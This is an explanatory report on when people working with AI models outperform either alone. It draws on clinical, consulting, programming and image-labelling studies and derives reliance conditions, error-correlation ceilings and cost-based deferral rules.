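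A better model gives people more good advice, but it also raises the score the pair has to beat. The hotel-review and bird-identification tasks described earlier illustrate both effects. The researchers used the same design, interface and participant pool for both tasks, and the model was 73% accurate in each. Only the people's own accuracy differed, at 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds.

If the person and the model made their mistakes independently, the model would be right on 69% of the hotel reviews that only one of them judged correctly. People who usually sided with the model would therefore do much better than the 55% they score alone. But when they overruled it, they would be wrong more often than right, unless they could recognise the cases where the model was mistaken. In practice, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the model alone.

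When only the person or only the model identifies a bird image correctly, the person is right 61% of the time. Overruling the model is therefore usually a good idea, and people can use its advice only for the images they find hard. This fits the synergy that these pairs achieved.

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better than the model at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the model and when to trust themselves. That would explain the pattern, but it remains a hypothesis, because the bird and hotel-review tasks differ in more than how skilled people are at them.

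For tumour grading, this means a hospital should find out whether its pathologists or the model grade better alone before it asks one to check the other. If the model is better, pathologists who have the final say will probably grade better with its help than they did alone, but worse than the model would alone.

### Whether creation tasks really gain more

People often summarise the 2024 results as a rule that pairs gain on creation tasks and lose on decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this may be because writing a document or making an image combines parts that need insight with routine parts, such as standard paragraphs, which a model can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the model each made the whole decision instead of dividing the work.

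A simpler possibility is that people were better than the models at the creation tasks and worse at the decision tasks. The 2024 averages support this. On creation tasks, pairs beat the model alone by 1.07 but the person alone by only 0.52, so people must generally have been ahead of the models. On decision tasks, pairs beat the model by 0.22 and the person by 0.65, so the models must generally have been ahead.

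The review tested task type and relative skill separately, which leaves open how much of the difference between task types comes from skill. A rough calculation shows that it could be all of it. The person was better in 121 of the 370 results. Suppose that 25 of those were among the 34 creation results, which leaves 96 among the 336 decision results. Now give every result the average for its skill group, 0.46 where the person was better and −0.54 where the model was:

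- Creation tasks: (25 × 0.46 − 9 × 0.54) / 34 = 0.20. The review found 0.19.
- Decision tasks: (96 × 0.46 − 240 × 0.54) / 336 = −0.25. The review found −0.27.

The number 25 is an assumption chosen to fit, and the calculation ignores the extra weight the review gave to more precise experiments. It can't prove that task type is irrelevant, but it shows that accounting for skill could eliminate the whole difference between creation and decision tasks.

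*AutoAnalysis* has the same overlap. Generative models clearly outperformed people on decision tasks, while the two did about equally well on creation tasks. Some individual experiments are also exceptions to the rule. The pairs achieved synergy when identifying birds, which is a decision task, but did worse than people alone when writing summaries, which is a creation task.

Relative skill is therefore the better guide. An organisation can measure it on its own cases, and again when the model changes. If models overtake people at writing and programming, as they already have on many decision tasks, any synergy those creation tasks now offer will probably shrink.

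### Clinicians with language models

Clinicians are a useful test because they are experts whose work includes both decisions and documents. For *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. The studies measured different things, so each average in the review draws on only two or three of them.

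In two studies that scored diagnosis and management together, the model raised scores by an average of 4.88 percentage points (95% interval 0.65 to 9.12). That interval applies only to the average; in a new setting, Wang and colleagues would expect an effect anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Diagnostic accuracy alone improved by an average of 59% in two studies, but the interval was so wide that the model could have made clinicians far worse or many times better. Across three studies, clinicians took about as long with the model as without it.

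Clinical documents improved in quality, but factual error rates stayed at about 26–36%. A hospital that scored only how well its notes read would count that as a success. It needs to measure errors separately from quality for creation tasks like this one.

Several trials also tested the model alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports how often clinicians included the right diagnosis among their top three for difficult kidney cases, and compares the result with an earlier trial by Everett and colleagues. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores from a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors used GPT-4. The last column of the table below shows how much of the gap between clinicians and model the pair closed, (*T* − *H*) / (*M* − *H*) in the notation used earlier.

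| Trial | Clinicians without the model | Clinicians with the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, two ways of working together | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| Nephrology trial | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

In all three trials, the model alone did better than clinicians without it and better than clinicians using it. The improvement from using the model in Goh and colleagues' trial was small enough to be due to chance. The share of the gap that clinicians closed by using the model varied widely, perhaps partly because the comparison groups had different resources. Clinicians without the model could use their usual reference sources in the trials by Goh and by Everett, but had no such help in the nephrology trial, which makes the model look more useful there.

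The nephrology trial also used prepared case descriptions. A clinician at the bedside can examine the patient and ask questions, so the model's lead may be smaller on a ward than on prepared cases.

### Consultants inside and outside the model's competence

An average can also hide that the same people gain from a model on one task and lose on another. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested this with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The "frontier" is the boundary of what a model can do well, and it is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction on how to write prompts.

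About half of the consultants had a task inside the frontier. In 18 steps, they developed an idea for a new product and planned how to bring it to market. Margondai and colleagues report that those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster. The quality of their work was also about 40% higher, according to Business Data Solutions' summary of the experiment, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026).

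The other consultants had a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Solving it required combining figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews. Business Data Solutions reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with it. On average, having the model made consultants about 19 percentage points less likely to be right, so there was not even augmentation.

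The two tasks differed in type as well as in their position relative to the frontier, though the experiment is often taken as evidence about the frontier alone. Planning a product is a creation task, while the business case had one correct answer. No group consisted of GPT-4 working alone, so the results measure augmentation and can't show synergy. Still, the business case is strong evidence that skilled people don't reliably notice when a fluent answer is wrong, even on a problem that most of them could have solved.

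*Organization Science* published the study in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026), when GPT-4 was three years old. An organisation shouldn't rely on the two tasks to judge what current models can do, and would need to look for the boundary again with the model it plans to use.

In a later Harvard study, described in *coding was never a bottleneck* from the publisher O'Reilly, researchers gave 78 workers an AI tool for tasks outside their own expertise. Everyone brainstormed about equally well with it, but when carrying out the work, those whose skills were furthest from the task did 13% worse than experts in the field. If that holds elsewhere, an organisation that tests a model only at the ideas stage will overestimate how far it can replace expertise.

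### Experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied 16 programmers who knew their projects unusually well, having worked on them for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects were large and open-source, meaning that anyone can read the code and help to improve it. The programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing a bug, which took about two hours each on average. For almost every job, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in early 2025.

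The programmers' tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut. The finished code was of similar quality with and without AI, so the extra time did not appear to improve the work.

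Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. If a rejected suggestion means starting again, then by the earlier rule on checking time, a suggestion saves time only when checking it takes less than 44% of the time needed to write the code unaided.

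The slowdown was greater on tasks that the programmers knew better. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers said the model lacked the unwritten knowledge that regular contributors had. Becker and colleagues think these are likely causes, but with only 16 participants they couldn't test each one reliably.

Other programmers have gained from similar tools. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, people who wrote a simple web server with AI finished 56% faster. That task was small and self-contained, and the models' training data probably included many examples of it. Margondai and colleagues cite field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with AI completed 26% more tasks and junior staff gained most. The number of completed tasks can rise because people split their work into smaller pieces, so it is weaker evidence than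 the time taken on a job defined in advance. Even so, "programming" is evidently too broad a category to predict a gain, and the size of the codebase and the programmer's knowledge of it matter more.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first (METR, 2026). The returning programmers were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect on speed.

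METR nevertheless thinks that AI was probably saving programmers more time by early 2026 than these figures suggest, because the trial had begun to lose the people and tasks that gained most. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, which made it hard to measure the time spent on either. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. METR is now considering shorter and more intensive trials, fixed tasks, and designs in which each person either always or never uses AI.

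Surveys are easier to run, but their answers are hard to trust. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI affected the speed and value of their work. A programmer who uses AI to quickly build a chart nobody needed works faster but adds little value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the medians for the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

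Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial in which programmers were slower with it. Both findings could be true because the two groups did different work, but METR has reasons to suspect that respondents exaggerated. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more, and in the two cases where METR could see the resulting work, it was confident that they had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The lowest estimates came from METR's own staff, who knew how far the programmers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

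To find out whether a model saves time, an organisation therefore has to time some of the work without it. The second trial suggests that it is better to do this early, before staff become unwilling to work without the model.

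## Working out whether a combination can beat its members

Before anyone starts working with the model, an organisation can estimate the most that joint work could achieve. To do this, it needs a pilot in which the person and the model separately answer the same cases, and it needs to know the right answers or learn them later.

### Who is right when

Hemmer and colleagues illustrate the idea with 25 invented cases. The model makes 13 errors, the person makes 15, and they both fail on the same five cases:

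| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 2 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 5 |

The model alone gets 12 cases right and the person gets 10. A pair that always chose the right answer when either of them had it would get 20 right, or 80%. This is the ceiling for choosing between their two answers, since it counts every case where at least one of them is right. Any gain comes from the 18 cases where only one of them is right. On a yes-or-no question, these are the cases where the person and the model disagree.

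The same reasoning works for any pilot. Let *b* be the share of cases that both get right, *h* the share that only the person gets right, and *m* the share that only the model gets right. Then:

- *H* = *b* + *h*
- *M* = *b* + *m*
- ceiling = *b* + *h* + *m*

Suppose the pair picks the right answer in a share *r* of the disagreements and changes nothing where the two agree. Its score is *T* = *b* + *r*(*h* + *m*), so it achieves synergy only if *r* is greater than max(*h*, *m*) / (*h* + *m*). In the example, the pair has to resolve more than 10 of the 18 disagreements (56%) correctly.

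This threshold is never below 50%, because tossing a coin at every disagreement gives the average of *H* and *M*, which can't beat the better of the two. The largest possible gain over the better member is the smaller of *h* and *m*, the share of cases that only the weaker member gets right. If a model is right on 97 cases in 100 and the person would catch one of its three errors, joint work can add at most one percentage point, so the organisation may not need to test the combination further.

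A pair can exceed the ceiling when there are more than two possible answers. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and a model that finds no cancer. By comparing the model's reasons with the patient's history, the radiologist might reach a third answer, a benign tumour, which is correct. In a yes-or-no task, the pair can exceed the ceiling only by rejecting an answer that both gave.

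### Following each case to the final decision

The ceiling indicates what is possible, but the pilot needs a second stage to show what people do with the model's answers. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) record whether the person's first answer, the model's answer and the final decision were each right. This gives eight combinations, which they call reliance patterns. In the table, each pattern lists the person, the model and the final decision in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The counts come from two of the studies they analysed, one on knee scans and one on growths in the bowel.

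| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the decision | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the decision was wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | The person rightly overruled the model | 202 | 954 |
| 010 | The person wrongly overruled the model (underreliance) | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | The person rightly gave way to the model | 46 | 827 |
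| 100 | The person wrongly gave way to the model (overreliance) | 21 | 540 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the decision was right | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the decision | 82 | 1,126 |

Campagner and colleagues then define three conditions:

- Human Correction holds if 101 is more common than 010. In other words, when the person overrules the model, the person is usually right.
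- Algorithmic Correction holds if 011 is more common than 100. When the person gives way, the model is usually right.
- Agreement holds if the final decision always matches the two answers when they are the same, which rules out 110 and 001.

Their first theorem is that, when Agreement holds, a pair achieves synergy if and only if both kinds of correction hold. The proof takes a few lines. The pair does better than the model in patterns 101 and 001, and worse in 010 and 110. It does better than the person in 011 and 001, and worse in 100 and 110. In every other pattern they score the same. If each pattern's code stands for its share of cases, then:

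- *T* − *M* = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)
- *T* − *H* = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110)

Agreement makes the last bracketed term zero in both equations. The pair then beats the model exactly when Human Correction holds, and beats the person exactly when Algorithmic Correction holds. Synergy means beating both, so it requires both conditions. If Agreement fails, the equations still hold, but for synergy each correction has to outweigh whatever the pair loses by changing answers that the person and the model shared.

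A pair that beats the better member also beats the weaker one, so an organisation whose model is better than its staff only has to check Human Correction, which means checking whether staff were right in more than half of the cases where they overruled the model. If the staff are better, it can instead check whether the model was right in more than half of the cases where staff gave way to it. An organisation can use the theorem to decide what to count, but not to make people better at choosing.

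### Knee scans and bowel videos

In the knee study, 12 radiologists looked for lesions on MRI scans. Each gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated AI, and then made a final decision. The radiologists alone were right 76.3% of the time, the simulated AI 80.2%, and the two together 77.3%. The ceiling was 94.6%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The radiologists and the model disagreed in 507 cases. Only the model was right in 284 of these, and only the radiologist in 223. If the radiologists changed nothing where the two agreed, they had to resolve more than 284 of the 507 correctly, or 56.0%, to beat the model. They resolved 248 correctly, or 48.9%, which is slightly worse than choosing at random. They also changed a few answers where the two had agreed, 11 for the worse and one for the better, but this made little difference.

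The patterns also show that the main problem was underreliance. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of the 507 disagreements and were wrong in 238 of those, so Human Correction failed. They switched to the model's answer only 67 times, and the model was right in 46 of those. Overall, they accepted 16% of the 284 right answers that only the model had.

The colorectal study had a lower ceiling and a better result. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) asked 21 endoscopists to watch 504 colonoscopy videos and judge whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. At least two weeks later, the endoscopists watched the same videos with a real AI system's diagnoses on the screen. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, the endoscopists were right 76.9% of the time alone, the model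 72.9%, and the two together 80.2%, with a ceiling of 87.0%. The pairs resolved 1,781 of 2,572 disagreements (69.2%) correctly. They needed to resolve more than 58.1% correctly to beat the endoscopists alone.

Confidence seems to have helped the endoscopists choose between their own diagnosis and the model's. The model's diagnosis could change from one video frame to the next, and they took a steady diagnosis as a sign of confidence. When the model's confidence seemed very high, they switched to its answer in 89% of disagreements, compared with 28% when it seemed very low. These impressions were useful because the model was right 91% of the time when its confidence seemed very high and 67% when it seemed very low. When the endoscopists felt surer of their own diagnosis, they were more accurate and less likely to switch.

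However, the synergy depends partly on how one scores the model. In roughly 1,500 of the 10,580 readings, the endoscopists found the model's output uncertain or didn't notice it. The 72.9% accuracy figure for the model counts all of these as errors. Without them, its accuracy was 84.9%. So in some of the cases counted as rightly overruling the model, it had given no clear answer.

The hospital could have used the model's diagnosis when it was clear and the endoscopist's unaided diagnosis when it wasn't. This rule would have matched the pair's 80.2% if the endoscopists were right on about 52% of the unclear readings. They were right on 52% of all the readings counted as model errors, which include the unclear ones, so the rule might have done as well as joint work, but the counts aren't enough to confirm this.

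The two readings were at least two weeks apart, which adds another uncertainty. A fifth of the pair's gain over the endoscopists alone is due to changed answers on cases that the endoscopist and the model had both got right or both got wrong. Some of that fifth may come from watching the video a second time, and no group watched it twice without the model for comparison.

### All seven studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the same analysis to seven sets of clinical data. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. The last two columns give the share of disagreements that the pair resolved correctly and the share it had to exceed.

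| Task | AI | Person | Model | Together | Resolved correctly | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | Simulated | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 48.9% | 56.0% |
| Heartbeat patterns on ECGs | Simulated | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 67.6% |
| Bleeding potential in the gut | Simulated | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 52.1% | 67.9% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | Simulated | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 55.9% | 57.4% |
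| Activity of ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 57.9% | 55.0% |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | Real | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 85.6% | 51.5% |
| Colorectal growths | Real | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 69.2% | 58.1% |

All seven achieved augmentation, and three also achieved synergy. When each worked alone, the person did better than the model in those three cases and worse in the other four, which fits the pattern in the larger reviews.

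In each of the four failures, doctors kept their own answer in at least two-thirds of their disagreements with the model, and when only the model was right, they rejected its answer more often than they accepted it. These counts suggest that doctors corrected the model often enough but in the wrong cases. That explanation fits better than the "dominance trap" proposed by Campagner and colleagues, in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it. Encouraging doctors to challenge the model more would probably make these results worse.

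There are also reasons to be cautious about the successes. In the colitis study, the pair made 70 more correct decisions than the doctors alone, but 37 of these came from changed answers in cases where the doctor and the model had agreed, so the model may have had little to do with them. The X-ray study had the largest gain, about nine points, but used only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. That would give 84 decisions, but the study's total is 288. The knee and ECG totals have similar discrepancies.

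Only one of the five studies that used a simulated AI achieved synergy, while both studies with real systems did. Seven studies are too few to show that real systems work better. But using a simulated AI does matter for the ceiling on a combination's performance, because its errors need not fall on the cases that are hard for a real model.

### Different information and different abilities

A combination can do much better than its members only if the person and the model are right on different cases, because they have either different information or different abilities. Hemmer and colleagues tested each of these two causes in a separate experiment.

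In the test of information, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. The model knew each house's street, city, size, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants saw the same facts, and about half also saw a photograph, which the model did not have. Each participant made an estimate, saw the model's estimate with a range of uncertainty, and then gave a final price. The table shows the average error, so lower is better.

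| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Together | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Possible gain from always choosing the closer estimate | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Share of that gain that people captured | 34% | 45% |

Only the pairs with the photograph beat the model by more than chance could explain. The photograph raised the possible gain, and people also achieved more of it. They lost some of the benefit by moving away from estimates that had been closer to the truth. After those losses, their error was still $15,071, or about 9%, lower than the model's.

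For the test of abilities, 144 people identified objects in 15 blurred images, with help from one of two models. The researchers trained the first model in the usual way and the second partly on people's answers, to encourage it to learn the images that people found difficult. Each model was wrong on 4 of the 15 images, but the second model's errors were on images that people found easy.

People alone were wrong about 30% of the time. This fell to 24.7% with the ordinary model and 14.6% with the complementary model. The possible gain from choosing the right answer was 6.4 percentage points with the ordinary model and 24.8 with the complementary one. People achieved 58% of the first gain and 89% of the second, so they recognised most of the complementary model's mistakes, probably because those images were easy for them. But they also lost about 10 points with that model, mainly by rejecting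 correct answers.

The researchers' choice of images accounts for much of the size of this effect. They picked 15 images on which the complementary model and the ordinary one scored the same but made different mistakes. On the full test set, the complementary model was wrong 33.75% of the time, compared with 26.66% for the ordinary one. The experiment shows that a model's errors can matter as much as its accuracy, but an organisation that trained a model this way might have to give up some accuracy to get useful differences.

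### Errors on the same cases

Correlation between the person's errors and the model's reduces the ceiling. If the two have error rates *e*ₕ and *e*ₘ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the share of cases that both get wrong as:

*e*ₕ*e*ₘ + *ρ* × √(*e*ₕ(1 − *e*ₕ) × *e*ₘ(1 − *e*ₘ))

If a person and a model are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), both are wrong on 4% of cases, so the ceiling on their combined accuracy is 96%. If *ρ* is 0.5, both are wrong on 12%, and the ceiling is 88%. If *ρ* is 1, they make the same mistakes, and the model adds nothing.

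Counts from the clinical studies give a correlation between human and AI errors of about 0.04 for the knee scans and 0.36 for the bowel videos. If the knee model's errors had been as correlated with the radiologists' as in the bowel study, the ceiling would have been about 89% instead of 94.6%. The knee study used a simulated AI, so a hospital planning to use a real one shouldn't count on the higher figure.

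In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how closely two members' underlying confidence in each possible label for an image moved together. They collected 28,997 answers from 145 people on 4,800 distorted images, and ran five image-recognition models on the same images. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a model, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two models. Because these are correlations in confidence, they aren't directly comparable with the error correlations above.

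People and models therefore gave more independent evidence than two people or two models. When a formula combined the answers, adding a model to a person could improve accuracy more than adding a second person, even if the model was less accurate than either person. This is relevant to services such as breast screening that already pay for two readers. However, the comparison with a second person does not show whether a doctor who sees the model's answer would combine it with their own as well as a formula does.

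The advantage held only when the person and the model were of similar accuracy. A large difference makes synergy hard because it raises the disagreement threshold. If two independent members are each right 80% of the time, the pair has to resolve just over 50% of disagreements correctly. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 90%, the pair has to resolve more than 79% correctly to beat its better member. The weaker member's answer is then worth following only when there is strong reason to think the case is an exception.

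Confidence ratings can make a combination more accurate. On the most distorted images, Steyvers and colleagues' formula was right 63.6% of the time when it used only the two members' answers, and 72.2% when it also used their confidence. The model's confidence helped more than the person's, perhaps because the model scored all 16 labels while the person rated only the chosen one. An organisation can easily collect people's confidence in a pilot by asking how sure they are before they see the model's answer.

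The evidence on correlation is less encouraging for language models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's and language models' predictions of future events and social science results, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Asking the model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

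They also prove that this matters more when nobody knows how accurate the model is. If a decision maker knows how the person's forecasts, the model's forecasts and the truth are related, any new information in the model's forecast can improve on the person's. If the model's accuracy is uncertain, a rule that is guaranteed to help exists only when, in their simplest case,

*γ* < *δ* × *v*

Here *γ* is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the model's (covariance measures how far two quantities vary together), *δ* is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. If the errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any model whose forecasts reliably vary with the truth satisfies the condition. If the errors tend to go in the same direction,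 the model has to be more accurate or the person less accurate. This guarantee covers augmentation, and synergy would be harder to guarantee. A pilot is worthwhile because testing the model against known answers narrows the plausible range of *δ*.

### What the calculation leaves out

Synergy is a comparison between averages, and Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that it can hide differences between groups, among other things. Suppose a pair gains 20 correct answers on 900 scans of adults and loses 10 on 100 scans of children. It gains one percentage point overall but does 10 points worse on children. Averages can also hide differences between types of error. In the colorectal study, expert endoscopists with the model became better at recognising adenomas but not at ruling them out. A hospital should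 therefore make a separate two-by-two table for each important group of patients, and for patients with and without the disease.

A的person and a model that are each right 55% of the time alone and 60% together achieve synergy, but they may still be too inaccurate to use. Measuring synergy also requires knowing the right answers, so a doctor can't use a good pilot result to work out whether the person or the model is right about the next patient. The result may also change when the model is updated or as staff gain experience.

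Finally, the gain has to justify the extra time. The colorectal pairs made one more correct diagnosis than the endoscopists alone for about every 29 videos. If consulting the model took an extra two minutes per video, each additional correct diagnosis would take about an hour of an endoscopist's time. An hour could be well worth spending to catch a cancer that someone would otherwise miss, but not to catch a miscoded invoice that the accounts department would find anyway.

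## Assigning cases to the model, the person or both

An organisation can use different arrangements for different cases. An accounts department could let a model code routine invoices, leave the most unusual ones to a clerk, and have the clerk consult the model on the rest. Whether this works better than a single arrangement depends on how the abilities of the person and the model vary from case to case.

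### When to automate and when to advise

In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) distinguish two kinds of complementarity. They use "task" to mean a single case, such as one image to label. Between-task complementarity exists when the model is better on some cases and the person on others. It favours automation, because the model can handle the cases it does better and people can handle the rest. Within-task complementarity, which favours having the model advise the person, exists when a person who sees the model's answer can tell whether to follow it.

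Their conditions for choosing between the two come from a short calculation. Take cases of one kind, on which the person alone is right with probability *H* and the model with probability *M*. Let *f* be the chance that a person who would have been wrong follows the model's right answer, and *w* the chance that a person who would have been right follows its wrong answer. An advised person is then right with probability

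*T* = *M* × (*H* + *f*(1 − *H*)) + (1 − *M*) × *H*(1 − *w*)

The first term covers the cases where the model is right, and the second those where it is wrong. Now divide the model's odds of being right, *M*/(1 − *M*), by the person's odds, *H*/(1 − *H*), and call the result *R*. When *f* is larger than *w*, the most accurate arrangement depends on *R*:

- If *R* is below *w*/*f*, the person should work alone.
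- If *R* is between *w*/*f* and (1 − *w*)/(1 − *f*), the model should advise the person.
- If *R* is above (1 − *w*)/(1 − *f*), the model should work alone.

Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time. With the model's advice, they switch to its answer in 70% of the cases where only the model is right (*f*) and 30% of the cases where only they are right (*w*). The person with advice is then more accurate than either the person or the model alone if the model's accuracy is between 63% and 90%. If *f* falls to 60% and *w* rises to 40%, that range shrinks to between 73% and 86%. If *f* and *w* are equal, advice can never beat the better of the two alone.

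Automation also frees people to do other work. Fügener and colleagues count this as a bonus for every case the model handles alone. In one version of their calculation, the person's accuracy was never more than 10 percentage points above the model's. When the bonus was worth a tenth of a correct answer, the calculation assigned the model every case that people had been doing alone. Advice remained worthwhile only if people were very good at judging it.

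### Sorting 100 images

The researchers used answers from an online experiment they had run in 2019 to see what sorting could achieve. Participants matched each of 100 images to one of ten categories, such as a breed of dog. One group of 146 worked alone, and another of 160 saw a model's suggestion. The model was right on 77 images. The figures below come from straight lines the researchers fitted to show how people's accuracy changed with the model's confidence. The column for the model assumes that the model's confidence is accurate.

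| Model's confidence | Model alone | One person alone | One person with advice | Four people without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 53% | 46% | 68% |
| 60% | 60% | 63% | 68% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% | 73% | 94% | 85% |

When the model's confidence was low, people did worse with its advice than without it. When its confidence was very high, people with advice did about as well as the model alone, so involving them did not improve the results.

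Fügener and colleagues then simulated the best way to assign the images, given enough human time for 100 answers. The model took the 64 images it was most confident about. The next 16 went to one person each, with advice. The last 20 went to about four people each, without advice, which used the remaining 84 answers.

A single person judging each image was right about 68% of the time. Compared with that, automating every image raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, to about 77%, having the model advise people on every image raised it by 11.7 points, to about 80%, and sorting the images raised it by 19.5 points, to about 88%.

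Most of the gain from sorting, 16.9 points, came from using the model in place of people on some images. Moving the freed people to other images added 3.0 points. Advice on the middle group reduced the gain by 0.4 points, so an organisation with similar data could leave that advice out.

In some subsets of the data, sorting was also no better than automating everything. Where people and the model found the same images hard, sorting gained 9.1 points and full automation gained 9.4. Where the model was much better than people, sorting gained 25.6 points and full automation 25.9. An organisation should therefore check for between-task complementarity before it pays for a sorting system. It can do this by breaking down the results of the pilot described in the previous section by the model's confidence.

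Nobody worked under the sorted arrangement, because the researchers took the answers from people who had seen all 100 images. Radiologists or clerks who see only hard cases all day might tire or lose their sense of what a normal case looks like. The model dates from the 2010s, so the split of 64, 16 and 20 does not show how many cases a current model should take.

### An example with 1,000 cases

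An invented example makes the trade-offs easier to follow. An organisation has 1,000 cases of three kinds and knows these accuracy rates from a pilot:

| Kind of case | Number | Model alone | Person alone | Person with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Middling | 300 | 82% | 81% | 88% |
| Hard | 100 | 55% | 70% | 64% |

On the hard cases, advice lowers people's accuracy because they follow too many of the model's mistakes. Four ways of assigning the cases give these totals:

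| Arrangement | Right answers | Cases that people see |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 883 | 1,000 |
| Model alone | 889 | 0 |
| Advice on everything | 910 | 1,000 |
| Model on easy cases, advice on middling, people alone on hard | 922 | 400 |

Giving people advice on all 1,000 cases already achieves synergy, but sorting the cases gets 12 more right with less than half the work. If people had time for only 200 cases, they could take the 100 hard ones and 100 of the middling ones. They and the model would then get 910 right, the same as with advice on every case.

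Suppose a new model is right on 75% of the hard cases and performs as before on the others. It should take the hard cases too, unless its better advice raises people's accuracy on them above 75%. If it takes them, the total rises to 927, and people see only the 300 middling cases. Hard cases should go to people only if people do better on them than the model does.

The example assumes that the organisation can tell the three kinds of case apart in advance. In practice it has to rely on a signal such as the model's confidence, and a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. If 18 of the hard cases looked easy and the model got them all wrong, sorting would do slightly worse than having a person look at every case with the model's advice. Before automating the easy group, an organisation should have people check a random sample of the cases where the model's confidence is highest.

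### The deferral rule

The 1,000 cases all had the same importance and human time was free. A deferral rule can include both costs. Let *e*ₘ be the probability that the model is wrong on a case, *e*ₕ the probability that the person is wrong, *k* the cost of the person's time and *L* the cost of an error. If the model handles the case, the expected cost is *e*ₘ × *L*. If the person handles it, the expected cost is *e*ₕ × *L* + *k*. The model should hand the case over when

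*e*ₘ − *e*ₕ > *k* / *L*

Assigning a case to a person is worthwhile only if they reduce the chance of an error by more than the cost of their time divided by the cost of an error. The same rule applies when the model advises the person, with *e*ₕ as the person's error rate after seeing the model's answer.

Suppose the 1,000 cases are invoices, and a clerk's time costs 50 cents per invoice. The clerk lowers the error rate by 15 percentage points on hard invoices and, with advice, by 6 points on middling ones. If an error costs $10 to correct, *k*/*L* is 0.05, so both groups should go to the clerk. If an error costs $5, *k*/*L* is 0.10, so the middling invoices should stay with the model. At $5 per error, leaving them with the model instead of sending them to the clerk lowers the number of right answers from 922 to 904, but it also lowers the total cost of errors and time from $590 to $530.

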